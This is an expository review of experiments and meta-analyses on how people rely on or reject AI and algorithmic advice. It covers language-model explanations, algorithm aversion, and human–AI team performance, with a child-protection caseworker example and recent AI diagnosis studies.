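*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result for language models. In its first experiment, 27 master's students were given visual puzzles in which they had to choose the missing shape in a grid. They answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 3.66 to 3.61. The explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81 but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

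Two further experiments gave each student a single form of help. One used puzzles and had 100 participants, and the other used LSAT questions and had 80, with 20 people in each condition. The AI was right on six of the ten items. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025, explained the puzzles in the first experiment.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Accuracy on puzzles | Accuracy on LSAT questions | Wrong LSAT answers that people corrected |
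|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.5% | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Reasons from a language model | 57.0% | 72.5% | 47.5% |
| Reasons from LSAT experts | Not tested | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| Probability of each option | 60.5% | 47.0% | 35.0% |

On the puzzles, people who saw the language model's reasons corrected only 16.2% of its wrong answers, while people who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%. The first version of the paper concluded that explanations substantially suppressed people's ability to recover from the AI's errors, but the revised version, which has a new title, reports that these differences were not statistically significant. The first version also gave the same test statistic for error correction as for accuracy, on both the puzzles and the LSAT questions. Two different measures would hardly ever give identical results, so at least one figure in each pair is probably a copying mistake.

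On the LSAT questions, people who saw the language model's reasons accepted 89.2% of its right answers, compared with 62.5% for people who saw no reasons, and also corrected more of its wrong ones. Their accuracy was 72.5%, higher than the AI's own 60%. Few experiments on explanations have found people to be more accurate than the AI helping them, and this result shows that fluent reasons can do more than persuade.

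The result is also very different from that of Bansal and colleagues, who found that explanations made people less accurate on LSAT questions when the AI was wrong. Those explanations were short arguments for whichever answer the AI gave, which the researchers had adapted from an exam guide or written themselves. A longer argument from the model itself may reveal more of its faulty steps. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written reasons suit tasks about written arguments, whereas people solving a puzzle have to translate the words back into shapes. Either account could be right, because the two tasks in their study differed in the model, the quality of the explanations and the probabilities as well as the subject.

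The ratings don't support the idea of a persuasion paradox very well either. The first version calls trust, confidence and clarity poor predictors of performance, but people were most accurate with the format they trusted most, which was probabilities on the puzzles and the language model's reasons on the LSAT questions. The ratings were misleading lower in the ranking, since people trusted probabilities more than the experts' reasons on the LSAT questions but did worse with probabilities.

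An LSAT question contains everything a careful reader needs to answer it. A caseworker's file is also mostly text, but it may not include the fact that makes a risk score wrong.

### Comparing the remedies

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* divides remedies for overreliance into those that make people consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. The first group includes cognitive forcing functions, which are interface features that make people think before they accept an answer, for example by making them wait to see the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such features made people accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so asking users which design they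 prefer may be a poor way to choose one. Palod and colleagues report a similar result from Bo and colleagues, whose interventions for language models reduced overreliance without making people's reliance more appropriate overall.

Having people decide first doesn't reliably solve this, as the student-dropout experiment showed. The first puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues suggests one reason the effect might vary. When the AI disagreed with students' first answer, those least confident in that answer switched to the AI's 82% of the time, and the most confident switched 36% of the time. Answering first therefore protects people mainly when they are sure of their answer, which helps only if they are also right. A caseworker who writes down a hesitant 9 may abandon it when she sees the 17.

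Confidence figures are easy to show and quick to read, and they did at least as well as explanations in Bansal's experiment and on Cohen's puzzles. They failed on Cohen's LSAT questions because the language model often assigned a very high probability to a wrong answer. As Palod and colleagues note, even accurate figures can make people's trust more appropriate without improving their decisions, because a figure of 70% doesn't identify which three in ten answers are wrong.

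Such figures may be more useful for deciding which cases need a person. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the puzzle answers would have been if the AI's answer had been used whenever its first choice was well ahead of its second, and the person's answer had been used otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, higher than for the AI alone or any group of participants. The calculation used answers they had already collected, so the policy still needs a fresh test. It also can't catch errors the AI makes with high confidence.

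Arguments on both sides make people more doubtful, but a reviewer needs more than doubt to reach the right answer. Bansal and colleagues tested a version that explained the AI's second choice as well as its first whenever its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less in those cases, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Palod's participants had an easier task in one respect, because they only had to say whether an answer was wrong, while a caseworker who rejects the AI's answer must also replace it.

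Cited evidence can help with both steps because it may contain facts the reviewer lacks. According to Palod and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that written explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong, while sources and inconsistencies in the model's text made them rely less on wrong answers. That experiment used general-knowledge questions, which a source can often answer directly. The maze results suggest that sources will work best when they are easy to check, so a link that opens the relevant police record should be more useful than a footnote naming the database.

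## Experiments on refusing a machine's judgement

Measures that make reviewers more sceptical can also make them reject good outputs, as Buçinca and colleagues found. Psychologists studied this failure well before today's language models, mostly with forecasting games. In these games, a statistical model predicts better than the participants, so people who refuse its help can expect to earn less.

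### Seeing a machine make mistakes

For *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 361 people in a university laboratory to play an admissions officer and predict how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. Participants and a statistical model used the same facts about each student, such as test scores and work experience. Some participants first watched the model make 15 predictions and learned the right answer after each one. Others made 15 predictions themselves, did both, or skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's predictions or their own on ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

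The model's predictions would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. But people who had watched it make predictions were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. The same thing happened when 354 other people chose between the model's predictions and another participant's. It also happened in two online experiments, with 410 and 1,036 people, in which participants ranked US states by airline passengers and made errors nearly twice as large as the model's. In the smaller experiment, though, the effect among people who had seen the model outperform them could have been due to chance.

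Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. In the first experiment, people who had seen no predictions rated their confidence in the model at an average of 3.04 out of 5, while those who had seen only the model's predictions rated it at 2.49. People who had made only their own predictions rated their confidence in themselves at 2.47, compared with 2.70 for people with no practice, but that difference could be due to chance.

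Some of this lost confidence was justified. In the larger online experiment, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The model actually got about 6 right, and people got about 2. People who had watched the model expected it to get 15 right, and people who had practised expected to get 8 right themselves. Both estimates were about half those of people with no experience, so on this measure people learned as much from their own errors as from the model's.

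After watching the model, people were about as confident in it as in the human, but most still made the costly mistake of betting on the human. Most people chose the model only if they were more confident in it than in the human. If reviewers behave the same way, a caseworker who thinks her tool is as good as she is will usually follow her own judgement. However, participants had to accept all of the model's predictions or none, whereas a caseworker can reject one score and keep using the tool.

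### Preferring the machine's advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then showed them a suggestion of 163 pounds, one pound below the truth, and let them revise their guess. People gave the suggestion a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. People also gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's when predicting songs' chart positions (0.37 against 0.21) and how much someone would like a potential date (0.38 against 0.26). The 119 researchers whom Logg and colleagues asked to predict the dating result expected people to prefer human advice.

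The two sets of experiments differ in what people compared and whether they had already seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg's participants had seen none, and in most of the experiments the alternative to the algorithm was another person. Participants in the 2015 experiments also preferred the model or were indifferent before they saw any errors. To test the effect of comparing the algorithm with oneself, Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people who had no information about past accuracy.

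| The algorithm's rival | People had not seen the algorithm's errors | People had seen them |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 88% chose the algorithm (Logg and colleagues) | Fewer chose it than among people who had not (Dietvorst and colleagues) |
| The participant | 66% chose the algorithm (Logg and colleagues) | Fewer chose it than among people who had not (Dietvorst and colleagues) |

A caseworker who has used her tool for a year belongs in the bottom right-hand cell, because she compares its scores with her own judgement and has probably seen it make mistakes. The results most favourable to algorithms therefore come from people in a very different position from hers.

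People who show algorithm appreciation can still rely on algorithms too little. Logg's participants moved less than halfway towards a nearly perfect answer even when they thought an algorithm had produced it. In a further experiment, 671 people received advice either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that had combined 314 people's estimates. They gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the person's advice a weight of 0.24. Logg and colleagues calculate that the best weights would have been 1 for the algorithm and 0.5 for the person, so participants underused the algorithm's advice more than the person's.

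Professionals may be harder to persuade. Logg and colleagues also gave forecasting questions to 70 people who worked in US national security and 301 online workers. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and with the algorithm's advice they were less accurate than the online workers. However, the accuracy result depends on only three forecasts, and in one of them the advice was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to an event that happened.

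In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (2023), Himmelstein and Budescu found that people preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics, but these preferences did not predict whether or how they used the advice.

### Uncertain outcomes and tasks that seem to need a person

*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine studies with 4,820 people, which found that people were less willing to use even the best possible algorithm when outcomes were harder to predict. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, the researchers varied the uncertainty in a forecasting task and let participants choose between their own predictions and the algorithm's. Greater uncertainty made perfect predictions less likely for everyone, but it made participants choose their own predictions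 more often, even when they recognised that the algorithm was more accurate on average, because they thought they had a better chance of being almost exactly right.

Dietvorst and Bharti think this happens because each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between being off by 10 and off by 12. Suppose the caseworker's dissatisfaction with an error is the square root of its size. The tool always misses by 4 points, so her dissatisfaction with it is 2. She is exactly right half the time and misses by 10 points the other half. Her average error is 5, which is worse than the tool's, but her average dissatisfaction is only about 1.6 (half of √10), so she would prefer her own judgement.

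*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 further studies, which found that people tend to predict the outcome they think most likely and prefer models built to do the same. Designers usually build statistical models to avoid large errors, which can mean giving a middle value that is seldom exactly right. People may therefore sometimes refuse a model's judgement because they disagree with its designers about what a good prediction is. In child protection, avoiding large errors is probably the better aim, because a score that is off by 10 could leave a child in danger, while a score that is off by 2 will often lead to the same decision as the right one.

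According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*, Dietvorst and Bharti conclude that waiting for better technology will not stop people from refusing a machine's judgement where outcomes are inherently uncertain. Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues suggest in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* that managers hesitate to use AI because a choice that was best when they made it can look wrong later, and this fear may add to refusal.

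People also refuse algorithms for tasks that seem to require intuition or feeling. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), which they summarised in *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), Castelo, Bos and Lehmann ran online advertisements for human and algorithmic advisers. For financial advice, viewers clicked on the human about as often as the algorithm (1.8% and 1.6%). For dating advice, 2.1% clicked on the human and 0.5% on the algorithm.

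This seems to conflict with Logg's dating experiment, in which people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to the opinion of 48 other people. But those participants were predicting a stranger's tastes, while someone who clicks on an advertisement may want help with their own love life from a person who understands it.

Castelo and colleagues also tested whether beliefs about ability cause the refusal, using forecasts of a stock index. Their measure of reliance on an algorithm was 0.41 when they described share prices as driven by numerical indicators, and 0.22 when they described prices as driven by feelings and intuition. This difference disappeared among people who had read that algorithms could create art and music and understand emotions. Those participants needed to read about such abilities in 2019, but anyone who uses a chatbot today has seen some of them, so doubts about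 what algorithms can do may well cause less refusal now.

### Three reasons for refusing

People may refuse a machine's judgement because they think the machine is less able than a human, because they tolerate its errors less than a human's, or because they want a human to decide for other reasons. All three reasons lead to the same behaviour, but evidence of a system's accuracy mainly addresses the first.

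Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates beliefs about ability from other preferences with a formula for how much more favourably someone judges the same output when they think a human produced it:

$$\text{aversion} = \frac{\tau_q}{\tau_q + \tau_\eta}(\mu_H - \mu_A) + (c_A - c_H)$$

Here $\mu_H$ and $\mu_A$ are the average abilities the person expects of humans and algorithms, so their difference is the perceived capability gap. The terms $c_H$ and $c_A$ measure how much the person dislikes accepting work from each, whatever its quality. The fraction measures how much the person relies on their expectations. It falls with $\tau_\eta$, the clarity of the evidence about this particular output, and rises with $\tau_q$, which is high when the person expects quality to vary little.

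Suppose the perceived gap is 2 points and the extra dislike of algorithms adds 0.5. If the fraction is 0.5, aversion is 1.5. If clearer evidence reduces the fraction to 0.1, aversion falls to 0.7. With perfect evidence, only the 0.5 from the extra dislike would remain, because the person could see how good the output was and would not need to guess from its source.

In March 2025, Antoniou asked 349 people in the UK to mark answers to five economics questions as correct or incorrect, paying them 50p for each accurate judgement. Some read that economists had written the answers, and others that AI chatbots had. People did not mark the answers more favourably when they thought economists had written them, whether the questions had clear mathematical answers or required judgement about policy. The evidence is useful because it concerns systems that people now know, but each comparison involved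 only about 68 people per group, so it could have missed a modest preference.

This formula has no separate term for intolerance of errors. A mistake could make someone lower $\mu_A$ too far, or make them dislike using the algorithm, which would raise $c_A$. The 2015 experiments suggest that both happen. Seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it, but this lower confidence only partly explained why they became less likely to choose it.

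Medicine shows how hard it is to identify the third reason. *Robophobia*, a law article by Woods that criticises bias against machines, cites evidence that patients prefer a human provider even after hearing that the human is less effective. But *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) reanalysed experiments by Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge and found that people preferred the human only when both had performed equally well, and preferred the AI when they knew it performed better. At equal performance, they may have valued human contact or doubted that the AI's record applied to their own case.

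### Letting people adjust the output

People accept an algorithm much more readily if they can change its answers. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey offered 288 people a bonus of up to $5 to predict how 20 school students had ranked on a maths test. They told participants that a statistical model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Three groups then chose between the model and their own predictions.

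| What people could do if they chose the model | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% |
| Move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 predictions | 73% |

People who could adjust the model's predictions predicted more accurately than those who couldn't. Those allowed to change its predictions by up to 10 percentiles moved them by less than 5 on average. In another experiment, the size of the permitted change made little difference to whether people chose the model, so they seem to have wanted some control but not a lot. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people who could adjust a model did not lose confidence in it after it made mistakes.

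This doesn't show that people adjusted the right predictions. Dietvorst and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's adjustments often made forecasts worse, and they expected accuracy to improve because more people would use the model. Adjustments reduced accuracy in the 2024 experiment *Putting a human in the loop*, which fits this explanation. Its algorithm was only as accurate as the human alternative, so persuading more people to choose it could not offset the harm from their adjustments.

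Most reviewers can already change or reject an output, so the practical question for an organisation is whether to limit that power. Limiting the size of changes prevents large mistaken overrides, but it also prevents large corrections. If a caseworker could move a score by only 2 points, a 17 that should be a 5 could be lowered only to 15.

### Explaining the machine

Explaining why a machine errs can also lead people to use it again. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, had university students look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable versions, unless they had learned why it might err. Knowing the reason increased their trust and reliance, even when this was unwarranted.

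Knowing about a tool's mistakes helps a reviewer if it lets her predict where the tool will go wrong. A caseworker who hears that her tool does badly with families new to the county can check those scores and accept more of the others. If she hears only that it makes mistakes "because families are complicated", she can excuse any error but doesn't learn where to look for the next one.

Other experiments deal with explanations of how a system works rather than why it fails. In *Making sense of recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that software was better than strangers, friends or family at predicting which jokes people would find funny. People still preferred human recommendations, partly because they thought they understood how humans made them. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found that people overestimate their understanding of doctors' decisions. They also found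 that brief explanations of how a medical algorithm reached its decisions made people more willing to use it, and a field test with advertisements for a skin-cancer app supported this result.

These studies show how to make people more willing to use a system. That usually improves decisions when the system is better than the person, as the models in Dietvorst's forecasting experiments were. But suppose the caseworker is right in 70% of cases on her own. She follows a tool in 40% of cases, and her choice of cases doesn't depend on whether the tool is right. A reassuring explanation then raises this share to 70%.

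| How often she follows the tool | Her accuracy if the tool is right 90% of the time | Her accuracy if the tool is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of cases | 78% | 62% |
| 70% of cases | 84% | 56% |

The same explanation raises her accuracy by 6 percentage points with the good tool and lowers it by 6 with the bad one. An explanation that improved her judgement would lead her to use the good tool more and the bad one less. An experiment with only a superior algorithm cannot show whether an explanation improves people's judgement or makes them more willing to agree, unless it counts right and wrong outputs separately.

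### When refusal is reasonable

Woods argues that people should ask whether an algorithm outperforms the current method, rather than whether it has any flaws. That is the right starting point, and it means that participants in the 2015 experiments who rejected the model made a mistake. Participants wanted accurate predictions, many had just seen that the model made better ones, and they had no information about the students that the model lacked.

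Outside the laboratory it is often much harder to know whether the person or the machine is better. Woods compares Tesla's reported rate of one accident per 3.34 million miles with its semi-autonomous features switched on to a US average of one crash per 492,000 miles. But human drivers were supervising the Teslas, and people may use such features more on easier roads, so the comparison can't establish that the machine drives better than a person. Similarly, a caseworker may reasonably doubt her tool's published accuracy if its developers tested it in another county, or if nobody has checked it since her county changed how staff record reports.

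Refusing a single output is different from refusing a system, because a caseworker may know something about the family that isn't in the tool's data. Unease about a score is a much weaker reason to reject it, unless she has recorded when she felt uneasy and found that those scores were usually wrong.

Some people want a human decision-maker for reasons other than accuracy. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) warns against treating all resistance as irrational, since it can express principled concerns about agency and dignity. A patient who accepts a slightly less accurate diagnosis to talk to a doctor is making a choice about their own care. A caseworker's position is different because the family bears the consequences of her decision. If the family wants a person to hear its side, the county has a reason to provide one, but the caseworker's dislike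 of the tool does not justify giving the family a less accurate decision.

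## What pooled studies show about perceived ability

Experiments on aversion and appreciation use different tasks, systems and kinds of participant, so no single one can show how much a machine's perceived ability matters in general. A meta-analysis combines many experiments on a similar question. Researchers convert the results to a common scale and average them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. They then check whether the results differ between kinds of experiment.

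The common scale is often Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary:

$$d = \frac{\text{average for the AI} - \text{average for the human}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Suppose caseworkers rate how willing they are to follow a risk score, from 1 to 7. Those who think a tool produced the score give an average rating of 4.0, and those who think a colleague produced it give 4.5. If the standard deviation is 1, d is −0.5, with the minus sign showing a preference for the human. If the ratings follow bell curves and we pick one person at random from each group, the person rating the colleague's score will give the higher rating about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if d were 0.

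Comparisons between kinds of experiment are weaker evidence than the experiments themselves, because researchers randomly assign people to groups but not tasks to experiments. If aversion is stronger in medical experiments than in financial ones, any other difference between the two sets could be the cause.

### Ability and personal treatment

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 people. The studies covered 93 decision contexts, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025). Qin and colleagues propose that people prefer AI to a human only when they think the AI is more capable than humans at the task and don't think the task calls for personal treatment. Detecting fraud meets both conditions, but therapy and job interviews don't, because people feel a human is better able to recognise their unique circumstances.

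Where both conditions held, the average d was 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37), a modest preference for AI. Elsewhere it was −0.50 (−0.63 to −0.37). The second figure combines three situations, which the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* separates. One version of the analysis splits the contexts at the median rating for ability and for the need for personal treatment, so "higher" ability in the table means higher than in a typical context, not necessarily higher than a human's.

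| AI's rated ability | Need for personal treatment | Average d | 80% prediction interval | Average d in a version without 8 outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Lower | 0.20 | −0.26 to 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Higher | Higher | −0.36 | −0.88 to 0.15 | −0.43 |
| Lower | Higher | −0.40 | −1.15 to 0.35 | −0.36 |
| Lower | Lower | −0.70 | −1.87 to 0.46 | −0.47 |

For impersonal tasks, average d is 0.90 higher where the AI's rated ability is higher, but for personal tasks the difference is only 0.04. If these figures are right, evidence that a system is accurate could make people much more willing to accept it for sorting documents, but only slightly more willing to accept it for choosing a therapist.

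The caseworker's tool is hard to place in this table. A family under investigation would surely want someone to consider its particular circumstances, but a caseworker with forty reports to rank may see the task as impersonal sorting. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* similarly notes that a recruiter may regard screening CVs as impersonal even if an applicant does not. Reviewers are usually in the recruiter's position, so results from applicants or patients may overstate how much reviewers object to a capable system.

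The bottom row of the table shows that, surprisingly, people disliked AI most when it seemed less able and the task was impersonal, rather than when it failed both conditions. This doesn't refute the theory, which predicts only whether people prefer AI or humans, not how strongly. Perhaps people have little besides ability to judge by when a task is impersonal, so a lack of it matters more.

A few extreme results may also have exaggerated the figure. Without eight outliers, it shrinks from −0.70 to −0.47, not far from the figures for personal tasks. That analysis also seems to use a different cutoff between higher and lower ratings, since the second row falls from 56 results to 27, far more than removing eight outliers could explain. When the lower-quality studies are left out instead, the figure is still −0.67.

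The evidence on ability is more robust than the evidence on personal treatment. Qin and colleagues also tried replacing the need for personal treatment with how emotional the task was. Where the AI's rated ability was higher, average d was 0.07 for unemotional tasks and 0.18 for emotional ones. Where it was lower, average d was about −0.5 for both. Neither positive figure is clearly different from zero, so people no longer preferred humans when the AI was capable, but they didn't clearly prefer the AI either. *From Tools to Agents*, a separate meta-analysis of 287 results from over 119,000 people, also includes capability among the key characteristics behind people's acceptance of AI.

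### Whose perception the ratings record

The main weakness in this evidence is that the ratings of ability came from coders rather than the participants. MIT Sloan explains that the coders rated how capable they thought AI was in each study's context. A coder who knows that most people dislike the idea of a robot therapist may rate AI as bad at therapy partly for that reason. The ratings would then match people's preferences even if beliefs about ability did not influence those preferences.

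The age of some experiments makes this worse. The supplement lists just over 80 articles published between 2000 and 2022, and AI had often changed a great deal between the experiment and the coders' rating of its context. Two experiments on medical advice, one from 2006 and one from 2021, could receive the same ability rating even though their participants had very different computers in mind.

The analysis therefore shows that people tend to prefer AI in the kinds of context where coders think it is capable. It doesn't establish that a caseworker would follow her tool more if she believed it was more capable. The stock-index experiment by Castelo and colleagues is more direct evidence for such an effect, because the researchers changed what participants believed about algorithms.

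The averages are also poor guides to any particular workplace. A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average, while a prediction interval gives the range in which a new study's result would probably fall. Even in the row most favourable to AI, the prediction interval runs from a clear preference for humans to a strong preference for AI. If results follow a bell curve with the published spread, about 28% of those in that row would favour the human, and about 22% of those in the least favourable row would favour the AI.

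Most of the articles, judging by their titles, study people on the receiving end of AI, such as job applicants facing automated interviews, diners served by robots, and readers of machine-written news. A few involve people who use an automated aid to find targets or make forecasts, which is closer to a reviewer's work, but very few seem to examine people supervising a system. Unlike a diner who dislikes a robot waiter and can go somewhere else next time, the caseworker has to deal with the next score and may be held responsible for it.

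Qin and colleagues also found that people preferred AI more strongly in what they said than in what they did. If a county surveys its staff about a capable new tool, their answers may therefore favor the tool more than their later decisions do.

### Aversion over time, and attempts to reduce it

*Not All AI Is Created Equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people in two decades of experiments on how consumers respond to AI. The average effect was a small aversion to AI (d = −0.21). The aversion weakened over time and was close to zero in the most recent years, particularly for judgements of performance or competence.

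Better systems are a plausible reason for that trend, since opinions of competence are the ones that should change as systems improve. Growing familiarity with AI or a change in the products researchers studied could also explain it. Whatever the cause, an average over twenty years is a poor estimate of how people feel about AI now.

Aversion was also weaker in more realistic experiments. Zehnle and colleagues wanted to know how much resistance to AI comes from the way researchers study it, and this result suggests that some of it does. People who imagine an AI doctor may object more than people who have a working product in front of them. However, even a realistic shopping experiment is very different from work in a child protection office.

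The two meta-analyses have conflicting results on robots. Zehnle and colleagues report the most negative responses to AI with a physical body, while MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) reports that Qin's team found a stronger preference for AI when it was a physical robot, such as a waiter in a restaurant. Both could be true if people respond well to robots in impersonal tasks and badly in others. But comparisons between experiments also need caution, because robots and software tend to appear in different jobs, and it's hard to separate the reaction to the machine from the reaction to the job.

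Qin's team also found a stronger preference for AI in countries with lower unemployment. Jackson Lu, a member of the team, told MIT that people who fear AI will replace them are less likely to embrace it. A caseworker could well have this fear about a tool that does part of her job. But countries with low unemployment differ from others in many ways, so the comparison can't show that fear of losing one's job is the reason.

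Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 results from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and found an average effect of 0.23. Changing the setting in which people use the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. The remedies they consider most promising include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

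Neither remedy would help a caseworker recognise a wrong score. If her manager tells her that 90% of her colleagues find the tool useful, she has a reason to trust it more in general, but she still doesn't know whether the score of 17 on her screen is right. Staff could also accept more scores because their colleagues do and then report that they find the tool useful, which would push the figure higher. Like reassuring explanations, these remedies improve decisions only if the algorithm is better than the people using it.

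### When the person or the AI is better alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) measured performance, whereas the meta-analyses of aversion measure preferences. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a reviewer does.

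The researchers measured effects with Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d that corrects for its tendency to overstate effects. People with an AI's help did better than people alone (g = 0.64), although the researchers found signs that studies showing this benefit were more likely to be published. The pairs did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the pair beat either one alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI did, adding a person reduced performance (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface, the same participant pool and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

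| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people using the AI were 14 points more accurate than people alone, but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. With the birds, people and the AI apparently corrected some of each other's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but there is also a simpler reason, which follows from the break-even arithmetic. When the AI is better, more of a reviewer's overrides are mistakes.

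This is a problem for an organisation that relies on its staff to correct a system that performs better than they do, but it doesn't mean the organisation should remove the reviewer. These experiments mostly measured overall accuracy, and Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may still be worth including if she prevents rare but very serious errors. An organisation may also not know whether its staff or the system performs better on its own cases until it has tested both.

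Dividing the work between a person and the AI may be better than having the person check all of it. Only 3 of the experiments assigned them separate parts of a task in advance. The average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but with so few results it could easily be due to chance. Tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, also had a positive average (0.19), while choices among fixed options averaged −0.27. A caseworker's decision to accept or change a score counts as a choice among fixed options.

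Vaccaro and colleagues considered the actual difference in ability but did not include participants' beliefs about it among the characteristics they compared. The pairs with a superior AI may have lost accuracy because people underestimated the AI, or because they knew it was better overall but still chose the wrong cases to override. Accuracy figures might help with the first problem, but the second calls for a way to tell which outputs are wrong.

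### Explanations with and without feedback

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence significantly affected how well the pairs performed, and they suggest that researchers may want to put less effort into both. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think it is too early to give up on explanations. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that the typical study had one session, about 30 cases, no practice and no outcome feedback, so participants never learned the right answers.

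Only 10 of the 74 included feedback. When people got both explanations and feedback, the person and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (g = 0.30, 95% interval −0.18 to 0.48). When people got explanations without feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.31, −0.48 to −0.11). In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. An average effect of explanations near zero could therefore hide a benefit for people who can learn from their mistakes.

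This idea is promising but not established. Only 24 results come from people who had both explanations and feedback, and none of the studies varied feedback at random, so the ones that gave it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. The −0.31 also doesn't mean that explanations did harm, because it compares the pair with the better of the person and the AI, not with a similar pair that had no explanations. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues is also evidence against the idea, since its participants got feedback every time and explanations still brought no significant gain.

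If feedback makes explanations useful, the caseworker is in a poor position to benefit from them. Berger and colleagues note that people learn less when feedback is late or noisy, and hers could take two years to arrive. Her county could instead let her practice on old cases, showing her the tool's reasons beside each score and the known outcome right after she decides. She would at least learn which kinds of reasons tend to accompany wrong scores.

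### Beliefs that lag behind ability

People form opinions of a system from what they have seen it do, and a new version can make that experience out of date within a day. Medical diagnosis shows how far those opinions could fall behind the system's ability. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI roles discuss a case, ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that it was right on 80.3% of 325 cases drawn from emergency department records, compared with 46.8% for doctors. On 304 much harder cases from a medical journal, the system was right 83.2% of the time and the doctors 36.1%. Lapid reports in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* that the doctors were generalists, who could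 use textbooks and the internet.

Most of this ability came from general-purpose language models. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 with a short prompt got 78.9% of the harder cases right, and that Microsoft's added layer made no significant difference on the emergency cases. A doctor who formed her opinion of AI from a disappointing chatbot in 2023 could badly misjudge the one on her phone today.

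Such a mistake would affect how she handles disagreements. Suppose she is right in 47% of cases and the AI in 80%, and their errors are independent. When exactly one of them is right, it will be the AI about 82% of the time, and more often if the same cases tend to be hard for both. If she believes they are equally good, she will expect it to be the AI only 50% of the time and side with herself far too often.

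The emergency cases were simulated, and a doctor at the bedside may notice things that are not in a patient's file. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) adds that the cases came only from patients admitted to the hospital and excluded those who went directly to intensive care. When a file lacked a test result, the simulator could make one up. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the cases corrected the official diagnosis in 13, though such errors would normally lower both scores and are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points. AI has also done well on real records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes an earlier study in *Science* in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors in experiments that included actual emergency department cases.

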